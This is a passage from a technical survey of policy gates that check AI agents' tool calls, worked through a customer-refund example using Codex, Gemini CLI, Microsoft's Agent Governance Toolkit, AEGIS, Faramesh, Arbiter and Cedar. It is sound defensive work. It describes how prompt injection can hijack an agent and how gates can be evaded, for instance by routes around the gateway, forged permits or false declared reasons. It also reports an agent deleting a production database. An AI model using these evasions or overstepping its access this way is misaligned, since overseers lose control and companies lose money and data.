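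Neither rule format has a field for an expiry date. A permission granted for one afternoon's work stays in force until someone edits the file, so the rules tend to become looser over time. Loose permissions can do serious damage. In a survey of 21 deployed agent systems, 15 of which had approval prompts, Wang and colleagues cite the coding agent Replit, which deleted a production database in July 2025. They attribute this to a sandbox configuration so broad that the agent could change live data during a development task. Codex's strictest-wins rule limits how loose the rules can become, because "always allow" clicks cannot override a `forbidden` rule.

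### Hooks and Prismor

Both agents also support *hooks*, scripts that the harness runs at set points in the agent's work. Outside tools can use them to add checks that the rule files cannot express. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes one called `PreToolUse`, which runs before a tool call. Codex sends the script the tool's name, its arguments, the current folder and a session identifier. The script can block the call, change its arguments or let it through. If the refund tool is on an MCP server, the script receives the amount as a number, and rule A takes a few lines (an illustration):

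```python
import json, sys

call = json.load(sys.stdin)
if call["tool_input"]["amount"] > 200:
    print("Refunds above 200 dollars are not allowed.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

If a hook exits with code 2, Codex blocks the call and uses the hook's message as the reason. Codex runs a user's hook only after the user has reviewed its definition, and requires another review if the definition changes. Administrators can install hooks that users can't switch off.

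OpenAI nevertheless calls this hook a guardrail, not a complete enforcement boundary. It doesn't yet cover every shell call, it doesn't cover web search, and an agent can often do the same work through another tool. Some faults also let tool calls through. For example, if a hook returns an answer that Codex doesn't support, such as a request to ask the user, Codex reports an error and runs the tool call anyway.

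Prismor is an open-source security tool that connects to these hooks. Its package listing, *Prismor*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and includes Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code among the supported agents. The tool checks each tool call against a policy and allows it, warns about it or blocks it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Prismor*). At first it only records what it finds, so users can check the record for false alarms before choosing which rules should block.

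Prismor's developers report a delay of 0.8 milliseconds per call across 10,000 simulated sessions. They also score the tool's ready-made policies for coverage and friction. The policy for everyday programming scores 31% for coverage and 9% for friction. The strictest policy, which cuts off the network and the shell, scores 100% for coverage and 90% for friction. The developers assigned these scores themselves, so the scores are more useful for comparing the policies than for estimating how many attacks each would stop.

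Prismor's fixed rules catch obvious prompt injections but are less reliable when an attacker rewords them. An optional guard sends unclear cases to a language model, and when it is on, Prismor is no longer purely a policy gate.

### Rule A as a shell command

Now suppose that the agent issues refunds with a command such as `refund 250 C-1042`. Codex's patterns cannot compare numbers, but they can list alternatives. The rule files use Starlark, a restricted language similar to Python, which can generate the list (an illustration):

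```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["refund", [str(n) for n in range(1, 201)]],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

A refund of 150 dollars matches an allow rule, so it runs outside the sandbox and can reach the payment provider. A refund of 250 dollars matches no rule, so it can either run inside the sandbox, where it fails because it has no network connection, or the agent can ask the user, who might approve it. The company can't prevent that approval by adding a rule that forbids all `refund` commands, because the strictest matching rule applies and the 150-dollar refund would be blocked too. It would have to turn off approval prompts, so that the sandbox stops every refund the list doesn't allow.

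Gemini CLI can refuse the larger refund directly (an illustration):

```toml
[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandRegex = 'refund ([1-9][0-9]?|1[0-9][0-9]|200) C-[0-9]+"'
decision = "allow"
priority = 200

[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "refund"
decision = "deny"
priority = 100
```

The first rule spells out the numbers from 1 to 200 as a text pattern. The pattern's closing quotation mark matches the end of the command, so nothing can follow the customer number. In Progent, the same limit is `amount <= 200`, which is much easier to read and also handles cents.

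Both rule files cover only refunds that the agent makes by running the `refund` command directly. The script `close_day.py` could still pay out 250 dollars if it ran with network access and the payment provider's password, so here too the password belongs on a separate server.

Neither rule file can enforce rule B, because neither keeps a record of earlier commands. A hook could keep a running total in its own database. Rule C depends on where a piece of text came from, which neither format can express. Codex's sandbox can cut off the network to stop commands from sending customer data anywhere, but then they cannot email the customer either.

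## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: a gate between the agent and its tool servers

If the refund tool runs on a separate server, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can put the gate in front of that server instead of inside the agent. The toolkit reads the requests an agent sends to MCP servers and forwards only those that the company's rules permit. Microsoft released it on 2 April 2026 under the MIT licence, with the code on GitHub (Microsoft, 2026).

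The toolkit is a public preview and is changing quickly. PyPI (2026), the Python package index, lists version 4.0.0 of the toolkit's MCP component, dated 29 May. Microsoft's *agt-policies* is an alpha release of the policy layer for version 5.0. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises companies to wait for stable packages before using the toolkit in production, and until then to pin exact versions and budget for migration.

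### What the toolkit checks

The agent's MCP client connects to a proxy instead of the tool server. According to Microsoft, the proxy intercepts only `tools/call` messages, so its rules don't cover data that the agent reads through other MCP messages. Separate scanners check tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and check tool results before the agent receives them.

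For each call, the policy engine receives the tool's name and arguments, and optionally a call identifier, an agent identifier and other metadata. Companies can write rules in YAML (a plain-text format for settings), Rego (the language of the general-purpose engine Open Policy Agent) or Cedar (covered in a later section). The engine returns a verdict to allow the call, deny it or require approval.

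Rule A might look like this in YAML (an illustration):

```yaml
version: "1.0"
name: refund-agent
rules:
  - name: small-refunds
    condition:
      field: arguments.amount
      operator: lte
      value: 200
    action: allow
    priority: 100
  - name: other-tools
    condition:
      field: tool_name
      operator: in
      value: [get_customer, send_email]
    action: allow
    priority: 50
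defaults:
  action: deny
```

A refund of 150 dollars matches the first rule, so the engine allows it. A refund of 250 matches neither rule, so the engine refuses it by default. Without the last line, the engine would allow anything that no rule covers.

A rule that denied amounts above 200 would be more obvious than an allow rule, but less safe. Microsoft's draft specification *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) treats a condition as false if its field is missing, and the result of comparing text with a number depends on the implementation. An amount written as the text "250" might therefore get past a deny rule. With an allow rule, the call is refused if the comparison fails.

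Each YAML rule has only one condition, so the first rule can't also name `issue_refund`. It would permit up to 200 dollars of store credit through any other tool with an `amount` argument. The gateway's separate list of permitted tools prevents this only if the company fills it in, because an empty list permits every tool. Rego and Cedar rules can combine conditions, but the engine evaluates them only when no YAML rule matches.

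YAML rules also have no verdict that sends a call to a person for approval. Instead, the company marks a tool as sensitive, and for every call to that tool, the gateway runs an approval function the company supplies. The function receives the call's arguments, so it could approve refunds under 50 dollars automatically and send the rest to a supervisor. If the supervisor hasn't answered yet, the gateway blocks the call.

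### One refund from request to log

Suppose an injected instruction leads the agent to request a $250 refund for customer C-1042. The client sends the request to the proxy along with the agent's identity. The toolkit gives each agent a cryptographic key that proves which agent is calling. It also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1000, which falls after violations, and a tool can require a minimum score. However, the key does not reveal an injection, because a hijacked agent still has its own key.

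The gateway first runs some simple checks. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), another draft specification, puts them in this order: the list of forbidden tools, the list of permitted tools, approval for sensitive tools, and a limit on the number of calls. The gateway stops at the first failed check. A Microsoft tutorial adds a search for forbidden patterns in the arguments and puts human approval last. The tutorial's order would save reviewers from approving calls that the limit then blocks.

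None of these checks compares the amount with 200. The policy engine does that, and it refuses the refund because no rule allows it. The refund server never receives the request. The gateway records the decision in an entry like this (an illustration):

```json
{
  "timestamp": 1796472000.0,
  "agent_id": "support-1",
  "tool_name": "issue_refund",
  "parameters": { "customer_id": "C-1042", "amount": 250 },
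  "allowed": false,
  "reason": "No rule allows this call",
  "approval_status": null
}
```

If the agent had asked for 150 dollars, the proxy would have forwarded the request, scanned the server's answer and logged the scan result separately.

The audit log is *hash-chained*. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes a recorded refusal to an approval, that entry's hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry. But someone who controls the whole file could recompute every later hash, so the company needs a copy elsewhere. The gateway can send each entry to an outside logging system as it writes the log.

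The log has two other drawbacks. It contains the full arguments of each call, so the entries for `send_email` may include customers' personal details. It also records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but does not verify the effect, as Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges. If the payment provider accepts a refund and later cancels it, the log still shows the refund as allowed.

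### When the gate fails

If the proxy crashes, the refund server receives no calls from the agent, as long as the agent has no other way to reach it. If the proxy hits an error while checking a call, the specifications require it to refuse the call. It must also refuse a call to a sensitive tool when nobody has set up an approval function.

One exception is an error from the Rego or Cedar engine. One clause of the policy specification requires the toolkit to skip that engine and, if no other engine returns a verdict, apply the default, which is to allow the call unless the company has changed it. However, a later clause requires the toolkit to refuse the call if it cannot communicate with such an engine. The refund policy avoids this conflict because its default is to deny.

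A more likely failure is that someone installs the toolkit and forgets to load any rules. The engine then allows every call, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The toolkit has a strict mode that denies calls by default and a command that checks which policies it has loaded.

### Running totals and customer records

The toolkit's YAML rules cannot express rule B. Each condition compares one field with a fixed value, so a rule cannot add the current refund to earlier ones, and Microsoft states that the toolkit does not yet correlate sequences of calls. The gateway does count calls, so a company could limit each agent to two calls in 24 hours. Together with rule A, this would limit refunds to 400 dollars a day. But the count includes every tool, so after looking up one customer and paying one refund, the agent could make no more calls until the next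 day.

Version 5.0 can express rule B if other code keeps the total. Its policy layer, the Agent Control Specification, keeps no record of earlier calls. Instead, the program that calls it, known as the host, supplies a snapshot that can include the session's history, as Microsoft explains. A Rego policy for rules A and B might look like this (an illustration that covers only the refund tool):

```rego
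package refund_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
    amount := input.policy_target.value.amount
    amount <= 200
    input.snapshot.refunded_24h + amount <= 500
}
```

As with AgentSpec, the host has to calculate `refunded_24h` from a shared record of payments and reserve the money before each refund. The policy makes the limit easy to read and review, but it can enforce the limit reliably only if that total is correct.

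The current version can't handle Rule C either. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post to Slack. The agent can copy the customer list into a public channel because the rules permit each action separately. The suggested remedy is to search outgoing text for patterns, which has the same weakness as Progent's phone-number rule.

The scanner for tool results could interfere with the refund agent's work. Under the gateway specification, email addresses count as personal data, and the gateway blocks suspicious results by default. A customer record normally contains an email address, so a gateway that followed the specification would block the result of `get_customer`. If the company redacted the record instead, the agent would lose the address it needs to write to the customer. The company would have to set the scanner to log such results or replace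 it with a scanner of its own.

Version 5.0 also supports information-flow labels, according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*. The host labels data by its source, the company gives each tool a clearance, and the policy compares the two. This makes it possible to write rule C, but the host must track where each piece of text came from, which is the hard part.

The new layer can also add a language model's judgment to the record that the rules use. A rule that depends on that judgment is no longer purely a policy gate.

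### Microsoft's figures

Microsoft reports that the engine evaluates rules in under 0.1 milliseconds, which is the full overhead only when the gate and the agent run in one process. When agents communicate across machines, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly for checking signatures and crossing the network. Both delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond. Microsoft advises developers to measure the delay in their own deployment.

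Microsoft states that the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten MCP risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, and partly covers the other three: exposed secrets, subversion of the agent's intent and unregistered servers. These figures come from matching features to risk categories and do not measure how many attacks the toolkit stops. For example, Microsoft lists a classifier as its answer to goal hijacking, a risk on OWASP's separate list for agents, but states on the limitations page that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning.

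### No other route to the tool

The agent must have no route to the refund server except through the gateway, and no payment password of its own. Otherwise it can pay refunds that never appear in the gateway's log.

The toolkit does not track which passwords and access tokens an agent holds, or withdraw them when a task ends. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, when an attacker could use it. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from a separate secret manager. It also recommends containers and network rules, because the toolkit is ordinary application software and cannot isolate a program from the rest of the machine.

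For the refund agent, the company should keep the payment password on the refund server and give the agent only a credential for the gateway. The refund server should accept requests only from the gateway, for instance by requiring a certificate that only the gateway has. Network rules should also block the agent's container from connecting to anything except the gateway and the model. The company can test this setup by sending a refund request from the agent's container straight to the refund server, which should reject it or be unreachable.

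The gate can also go inside the tool server. Microsoft (2026) offers a package that does this for MCP servers written in C#. The gate then checks every MCP tool call to the server, however the call arrived. But the company must be able to change the server's code, and the agent must still be unable to pay refunds directly through the payment provider.

The condition is much harder to meet for a coding agent on a developer's laptop. Tool servers there often run as local programs with the developer's own passwords, so an agent with a shell could start a second copy of a server without the proxy.

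### AEGIS: a wrapper inside the agent's program

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that intercepts calls inside the agent's program. The code is public under the MIT licence. A developer adds a line, `agentguard.auto()`, which modifies the libraries the program uses to communicate with a model. The gate works with 14 agent frameworks: nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript, and one in Go. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate server for a decision, which the library then enforces inside the agent's program.

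Like Progent's library, AEGIS covers tools that do not use MCP, such as an `issue_refund` function in the agent's own code. But Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass the modified libraries, such as a direct call to a payment provider. A gateway can stop such a call even if an attacker controls the agent's program, provided the network routes around the gateway are closed. Microsoft's toolkit also has adapters that run inside agent frameworks. Like Progent's library, these adapters are open to tampering, a risk noted in the toolkit's policy specification.

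The AEGIS server first extracts all text from the arguments, including text in lists and objects nested up to 32 levels deep, so that an attacker cannot hide a command deep inside an argument. If the nesting goes deeper, or there are more than 10,000 pieces of text, AEGIS treats the call as suspicious.

It then compares the text with 22 fixed patterns for known dangers, such as database attacks, shell commands and the names of password files. The text counts for more than the tool's name, so a harmless name does not hide a dangerous argument.

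Finally, AEGIS checks the call against the company's own rules, which are JSON Schemas. A schema can express rule A by setting a maximum of 200 for `amount`, but it can't express rules B or C. A language model can help write these rules, but ordinary code applies them.

AEGIS blocks calls that break a rule, allows low-risk and medium-risk calls, and holds riskier ones for a person. The agent stays paused while AEGIS checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes. The audit log is hash-chained like Microsoft's:

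Hₙ = SHA-256(dataₙ ‖ Hₙ₋₁)

Here Hₙ is the hash of entry n, dataₙ is the entry's contents, and ‖ means concatenation. AEGIS also signs each entry with a key specific to the agent, so an attacker who rewrites the log would also need that key.

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. The set included 11 database attacks, 11 prompt injections and 8 shell attacks. Three others hid their payload 9, 20 and 50 levels deep. AEGIS found the first two and flagged the third because it exceeded the depth limit. On 500 harmless calls, AEGIS raised 6 false alarms (1.2%), all for database queries with an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, including the trip to the decision server.

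Yuan and colleagues took the 48 attacks from published lists of known techniques, and AEGIS's patterns describe many of the same techniques. The perfect score therefore shows that the patterns work as intended, but it is little evidence of how AEGIS would handle an attacker who has read the public code and looks for wording that no pattern matches. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

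Fixed patterns are deterministic, so an attack that gets past them once will get past them every time until someone changes the patterns. They also miss harmful calls that contain no suspicious text. A refund of 5,000 dollars to an attacker's customer account contains only an ordinary account number and an amount, so none of the 22 patterns would match it. AEGIS would need the company's own 200-dollar limit on refunds to stop it.

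## Faramesh: a standard record of each proposed action

The same refund can look different depending on which tool the agent uses. Microsoft's rule for the refund agent reads the field `arguments.amount`, so it has nothing to compare if a second refund tool puts the figure in `value`. A running total for rule B that adds up calls to `issue_refund` also misses refunds paid through the other tool.

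In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) proposes translating every proposed action into a standard record and basing rules, logs and later reviews on that record alone. Fatmi's company, Faramesh Labs, also publishes a policy gate named Faramesh, which differs from the paper's design.

### One refund from two raw calls

Fatmi calls the record the *Canonical Action Representation*, and it has seven fields. The actor is whoever the agent acts for, and the target is the system the agent acts on. The operation is a verb from a fixed list, the resource is the object the action affects, and the parameters are the remaining arguments. The blast radius classifies how far the effects could spread. The context covers circumstances such as whether the system is a test copy or live.

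Suppose the company has an MCP refund tool and an older payment interface. The agent could request a $250 refund through either (an illustration):

```json
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-1042", "amount": 250 } }
```

```json
{ "tool": "payments.refund", "customer": "C-1042",
  "value": "250.00", "currency": "USD" }
```

The normaliser extracts the details that affect the outcome and discards the rest, including any explanation from the model. It replaces both tool names with the verb `refund`, turns the text "250.00" into a number and fills in the missing currency with a default. It takes the actor from the agent's verified identity. Both requests then become this record (an illustration):

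```json
{
  "actor": "support-1",
  "target": "payments",
  "operation": "refund",
  "resource": "customer:C-1042",
  "parameters": { "amount": 250, "currency": "USD" },
  "blast_radius": "one-customer",
  "context": { "environment": "production" }
}
```

Finally, the normaliser computes a hash of the record:

h = H(Â)

Here Â is the record and H is a hash function. Identical records have identical hashes, so a reviewer can find every request for the same refund, whatever tool the agent used. The company can also run old records through a stricter policy to see which refunds that policy would have blocked, without rerunning the agent.

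Fatmi's own refund example is easier, because the two calls differ only in the order of their arguments. A harder example treats `billing` and `svc_billing` as the same service, which assumes the normaliser has a table of such aliases. Someone has to write that table, and a mistake in it can let through calls that the rules should block. If the older payment interface takes dollars but the person writing the table thinks it takes cents, a request for 20,000 dollars is recorded as 200 dollars and passes rule A.

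The normaliser also needs a policy for calls it doesn't recognise. OpenFirma, a gate with a similar record, sorts actions into 15 classes and refuses any protected action it can't assign to one of them, according to Firma AI. This is safe, but every new tool needs a mapping as well as a rule.

### What normalisation cannot recover

The record omits the agent's reasoning, so a refund for a broken kettle and a refund caused by an injected instruction can have the same record. Fatmi acknowledges that no rule can then treat them differently. He is less careful about email, where he suggests that the record would help a gate distinguish a notice to a customer from a bulk mailing even when the tool calls are identical. That would work only if the records differed in something other than the call, such as a campaign number in the context field.

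Normalisation can't supply missing details either. If the agent asks to refund "the last order", the normaliser has to look up the order or refuse. The normaliser also can't determine what a script such as `close_day.py` will do, so someone has to guess the script's blast radius.

Similarly, Rule C fails because none of the seven fields records where an email's text came from. CaMeL and FIDES, covered in a later section, track this.

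### Permit, defer or deny

The gate computes its verdict from three inputs:

d = B(Â, P, S)

P is the policy and S is the recorded state, such as the money spent so far and any approvals. The verdict d is *permit*, *defer* or *deny*. The gate is deterministic, and it blocks the action if it crashes, times out or has no policy.

A deferred action waits for a person or for new information. When a supervisor approves a refund, the approval becomes part of S and the gate evaluates the request again. A supervisor's approval therefore can't authorize a $250 refund if the policy denies all refunds above $200. In AgentSpec, by contrast, a user who confirms the action overrides the limit.

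The state can include the day's refunds, so this design can express rule B. But the gate doesn't update the state, and in Fatmi's implementation notes the accounting happens after the permit is issued. If the agent has already paid out 400 dollars, two refunds of 100 dollars could then both pass. In Fatmi's test version, the permit contains a hash of the state, so the second refund fails if the total has changed by the time the refund tool checks the permit. Fatmi concedes that only locking the state would remove such races entirely.

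### Tying a permit to exact arguments

When the gate and the tool are separate programs, an agent could get permission to refund 150 dollars and then ask the tool to refund 1,500. It could also use the same permission twice. HARP Protocol's *HARP-CORE Specification* calls the first attack substitution and the second replay.

Fatmi's remedy is a *decision artifact*, a signed permit that contains the record's hash and can have an expiry time and a limit of one use. The executor, the program that carries out the action, must check the permit before it acts.

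Arbiter, an open-source gate on GitHub, uses permits of this kind. In *Arbiter*, yajasmalhotra explains that the gate converts calls from OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain programs into one format and checks them against Rego rules. If the rules allow the call, Arbiter issues a short-lived signed token tied to a hash of the request, the actor, the tool, the customer organization and the policy version.

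For a $150 refund, the refund server would send the call and its token to Arbiter for verification before paying. If the agent had changed the amount to $1,500, the hash would no longer match. The agent could compute a new hash but couldn't sign it without Arbiter's key. If it resent the original request, Arbiter would reject the token because it had already been used. In the project's demonstration, the first check succeeds and an identical second check returns an error.

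The hash works only if every program computes it from the same bytes. JSON allows the same data to have different spacing, field order and number formats, so 250 and 250.0 could produce different hashes. AegisAgent (2026), which ties human approvals to hashes, had to specify an exact format so that its Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust programs would compute the same hash.

Choosing what to include in the hash is harder. Suppose a customer returns two kettles from separate orders and is due 50 dollars for each. In Fatmi's design, the executor marks the record's hash as used, so if the record has no order number, the second refund looks like a duplicate. Adding a fresh request number to every record would fix this, but if the agent retried a refund after a timeout, the retry would look new and the customer could be paid twice. Including the order number works better, provided each order gets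 only one refund.

Schrock (2026) proposes a shared format in *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* and notes that hashes aren't directly comparable when formats select different fields. The August version, *CAID* (2026), therefore requires a declared list of *material fields* for each type of action. These are the details that make the action consequential, and the hash must cover them.

A permit also has no effect if the executor doesn't check it. An outside payment provider won't check Arbiter's tokens, so the company needs its own refund server that checks them and holds the payment password. The signing key needs protection too. Arbiter's local setup stores a signing secret in a file in the user's home folder, where a coding agent with shell access could probably read it and sign its own permits. The project advises users to pair Arbiter with isolated executors and limited credentials.

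Arbiter is alpha software under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its rules can use a list of recent actions, so a Rego rule could enforce rule B if that list included the amounts and covered the full 24 hours.

### What the public code implements

The original repository for the Faramesh gate is `faramesh/faramesh-core` on GitHub. It dates from 14 January 2026, and its code is mainly in Go. Companies write rules in the project's own policy language, FPL. In the syntax of Faramesh's *FPL*, the language's documentation, rules A and B might look like this (an illustration):

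```
agent refund-agent {
  default deny

  budget session {
    max $500
    daily $500
    on_exceed deny
  }

  rules {
    permit get_customer
    permit send_email
    permit issue_refund
      when amount <= 200
  }
}
```

This is shorter than the Rego version for Microsoft's toolkit, and the gate keeps the total itself. But the company should test which amounts count towards the budget. It should also check when the day starts, because a total that resets at midnight would permit 500 dollars just before midnight and another 500 just after, which would break rule B.

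The refund rule uses the tool name `issue_refund`, not a standard verb. The older payment interface would need its own rule, and the gate would block calls to it by default until someone wrote one. So default deny reduces some of the danger that normalisation is meant to remove, but it requires more rules.

Faramesh (2026) describes the gate's decision process in eleven steps, which begin with an emergency stop and end when the gate returns its verdict. Compared with the paper, the documented features are:

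| Fatmi's design | Public gate |
|---|---|
| Permit, defer and deny | Yes |
| Refuse if the gate fails | Yes, if it cannot write the log entry |
| Hash-chained log | Yes |
| Replay of old decisions | Yes, to test a new policy |
| Standard record before each verdict | Not among the eleven steps, though helper libraries can normalise and hash requests |
| Signed permit that the executor checks | Not documented |
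| No way around the gate | Depends on the operating system |

The gate controls API keys instead of issuing a signed permit. It removes the keys from the agent's environment and fetches one only after it permits the call, so an agent that skips the gate has no key to pay with. This works with payment providers that have no support for Faramesh, which is an advantage over Arbiter's tokens. However, an ordinary key isn't tied to one amount. If code in the agent's process could read the key, it could pay other refunds until the key expired, which takes 15 minutes in the sample policy.

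The project rates its own protection as strong only on Linux with administrator rights, where the operating system helps block other routes to the tools, and as partial on macOS and Windows. A later description from Faramesh nevertheless calls enforcement "non-bypassable" because every tool call goes through a local program, which is true only if the agent can't reach the tools another way.

The same description includes a sample policy that permits email within the company and defers all other email to a human reviewer. The policy would enforce rule C if the reviewer never missed anything, but someone would have to read every email sent to a customer.

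The gate's licence changed from MIT to the Mozilla Public License 2.0 between early April and late May. PyPI (2026) lists version 0.3.3 of its Python library, dated 17 May. The project is young, and its syntax will probably change.

### Timings without an agent

Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 computer with synthetic requests. Half of the decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61. The prototype gave 10,000 variants of a request the same hash. When 64 workers sent a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice. No direct call, altered request or outdated permit got through in tests of 10,000 to 50,000 attempts each.

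These tests used an executor that Fatmi built to refuse any action without a valid permit. They show that the checks work as designed, but not that a company could add them to all of its tools. The prototype also ran on Python, so the timings don't apply to the current Go program.

Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Fatmi defines coverage as 1 minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit, so taken literally, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, so the count may include attempts that the executor refused.

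The rest of the paper describes an architecture but has no experiment to support it. Its case studies of refunds, cloud administration, email and software deployment are arguments about what could go wrong. A larger run used 50,000 synthetic actions, but Fatmi gives no detailed timings for it and reports only that a stricter policy changed some old permits to denials. Fatmi didn't test with a language model, so there is no evidence of how many prompt injections the design would stop or how many legitimate tasks it would block.

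Progent was already making deterministic decisions at the moment of execution in 2025, although Fatmi also concludes that no existing system does this. The standard record is a more distinctive idea, but the public gate's documentation contains little about it.

### Two other formats

Fatmi's record is *derived intent*, which code works out from the call. A format can also include *declared intent*, which the agent writes about itself. SafeClaw, an open-source gate under the MIT licence, accepts a declared reason but ignores it when deciding. The Intent Declaration Primitive makes the reason available to the rules.

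Authensor's *SafeClaw Action Request Format* (2025) defines four types of action: reading a file, writing a file, running a shell command and using the network. SafeClaw's library intercepts the agent's tool call and builds the request, so the agent needs no changes. If a required field is missing, SafeClaw refuses the action.

Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes that agents submit a declaration before every action. The document is not a standard but an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards. It expires on 10 December 2026. It doesn't count as a reference implementation because it is a specification rather than code.

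| | Fatmi's record | SafeClaw | Intent Declaration Primitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | `actor` | `agent` | Signed token sent with the declaration |
| Proposed action | `operation`, a verb from a fixed list | `type`, one of four | Action name sent with the declaration |
| What it affects | `target` and `resource` | File path, command or web address | Object named in the token |
| Circumstances | `context` and `blast_radius` | `timestamp`, optional `session` and `metadata` | References to earlier attempts and to the mission |
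| Agent's reasons | Discarded | Optional `context`, for the log only | Goal, basis for the decision and confidence |

In Fatmi's record, `context` describes the environment and can change the verdict, while SafeClaw uses the same word for the agent's explanation, which can't change the verdict.

SafeClaw's format suits coding agents better than the refund agent. It represents a refund through a payment provider as a network request with a web address, but the amount is normally in the request body. A developer could put the amount in `metadata`, but SafeClaw doesn't use that field for decisions. It can enforce rule A only if the amount appears in the address or in a shell command, where a text pattern can match it.

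### Whether to trust the agent's reasons

Sato argues that a log of actions doesn't explain why an agent took them. Two $150 refunds may have identical records even if the agent paid one because a customer reported a broken kettle and the other because a complaint contained the words "approve all refunds". An honest declaration of the agent's reason would make the second refund easy for a reviewer to find. The gate writes the declaration to a tamper-evident log before the action runs, so nobody can invent a better reason afterwards.

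Declarations can also make refusals more useful. Under Sato's proposal, a refusal includes the reason, the actions still available and suggested next steps. An agent that tries again must refer to the earlier refusal and explain what has changed. Sato expects this to reduce wasted retries, which seems plausible, but offers no measurements. A gate could provide most of this help without asking for the agent's reasons, as Progent's refusal messages do.

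The case for letting reasons influence the verdict is much weaker, because the same model writes both the call and the declaration. Sato suggests that a policy might treat a direct human instruction differently from the agent's own inference. But if an injected instruction can make the agent request a refund, it can also make the agent claim high confidence and say that a supervisor asked for the refund. Recording this claim early prevents later changes to it but doesn't make it true.

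Sato also has the gate compare each action with the declaration afterwards and alert a person if they differ. This would catch an agent that declared a lookup and then paid a refund, but not one that declared a refund for a false reason and then paid it as declared.

Some of Sato's information is more reliable because it doesn't come from the agent. For example, the gate counts earlier refusals in its own log, so a rule can safely use that count to send repeated attempts to a person.

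A gate can also safely use a declared reason if that reason can only make the verdict stricter. For example, the company could send any refund with low stated confidence to a supervisor, while still applying rules A and B to every refund. A hijacked agent could avoid the supervisor by claiming high confidence, but it could still make only the refunds that the other rules allowed.

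## Cedar and Dogwood: from single requests to sequences of calls

Of the gates covered so far, only Faramesh keeps a running total of refunds by itself, using a built-in budget setting. Dogwood, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in August 2026, is more general. Its rules can refer to earlier tool calls, their results and how long ago they happened. Dogwood builds on Cedar, an older AWS language whose rules evaluate one request at a time.

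### A single request in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language with an engine that evaluates its rules. A program sends the engine a request with four parts. The *principal* is whoever wants to act, the *action* is what they want to do, the *resource* is what they want to act on, and the *context* contains any other details. A refund request might have these parts (an illustration):

```
principal: support-1
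action:    RefundTarget___issue_refund
resource:  the gateway that received the call
context:   { "input": { "customer_id": "C-1042", "amount": 250 } }
```

The gateway here is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, a paid AWS service that sits between agents and their tools, much like Microsoft's proxy. Its Cedar checks left preview in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The action's name combines the company's name for the tool server, `RefundTarget`, with the tool's name. The resource is the gateway, not the customer, so the customer's number is in the context with the other arguments.

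A Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests. The engine allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. Rule A takes one of each (an illustration, in which `<arn>` stands for the gateway's identifier):

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<arn>"
);

forbid (
    principal,
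    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<arn>"
)
when { context.input.amount > 200 };
```

A refund of 150 dollars matches only the first rule, so Cedar allows it. A refund of 250 dollars matches both, so Cedar denies it. A call to a new store-credit tool matches neither, and Cedar denies that too.

The company could instead have added the condition `amount <= 200` to the `permit` rule, but then a later rule permitting every tool would also permit a $250 refund. As in Progent, a limit that should hold even when new rules are added therefore belongs in a `forbid` rule.

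### Why Cedar rules are open to analysis

Cedar is stateless. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the same request gets the same answer regardless of what happened before it or the order in which the engine evaluates the rules. A checking program can therefore translate the rules into a logical formula about the four parts of a request. It can then search for a request that the new rules would allow but the old ones would refuse, as Progent's solver does.

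Suppose someone edits the refund limit and types 2000 instead of 200. An ordinary test catches this only if its author included an amount between the two. The checking program finds such an amount by itself and can show it to the reviewer.

Such comparisons are *decidable* in Cedar, meaning that some method always reaches a definite answer. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as one reason NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its agent sandbox, which a later section covers. AWS argues that a gate can scale only if its policies are easier for people to reason about than the agent's behavior.

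A newer AWS service, Greenlight, applies this kind of reasoning to agents' permissions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service flags conflicting rules and finds routes to resources outside an agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can also see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight was still in preview in early December 2026.

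Cedar looks at one request at a time, so it can't express rule B on its own. Another program could add up the day's refunds and put the total in the context, as Microsoft's version 5.0 requires. But then the most error-prone part of the rule is in that program, which Cedar's analysis can't cover.

### The event history

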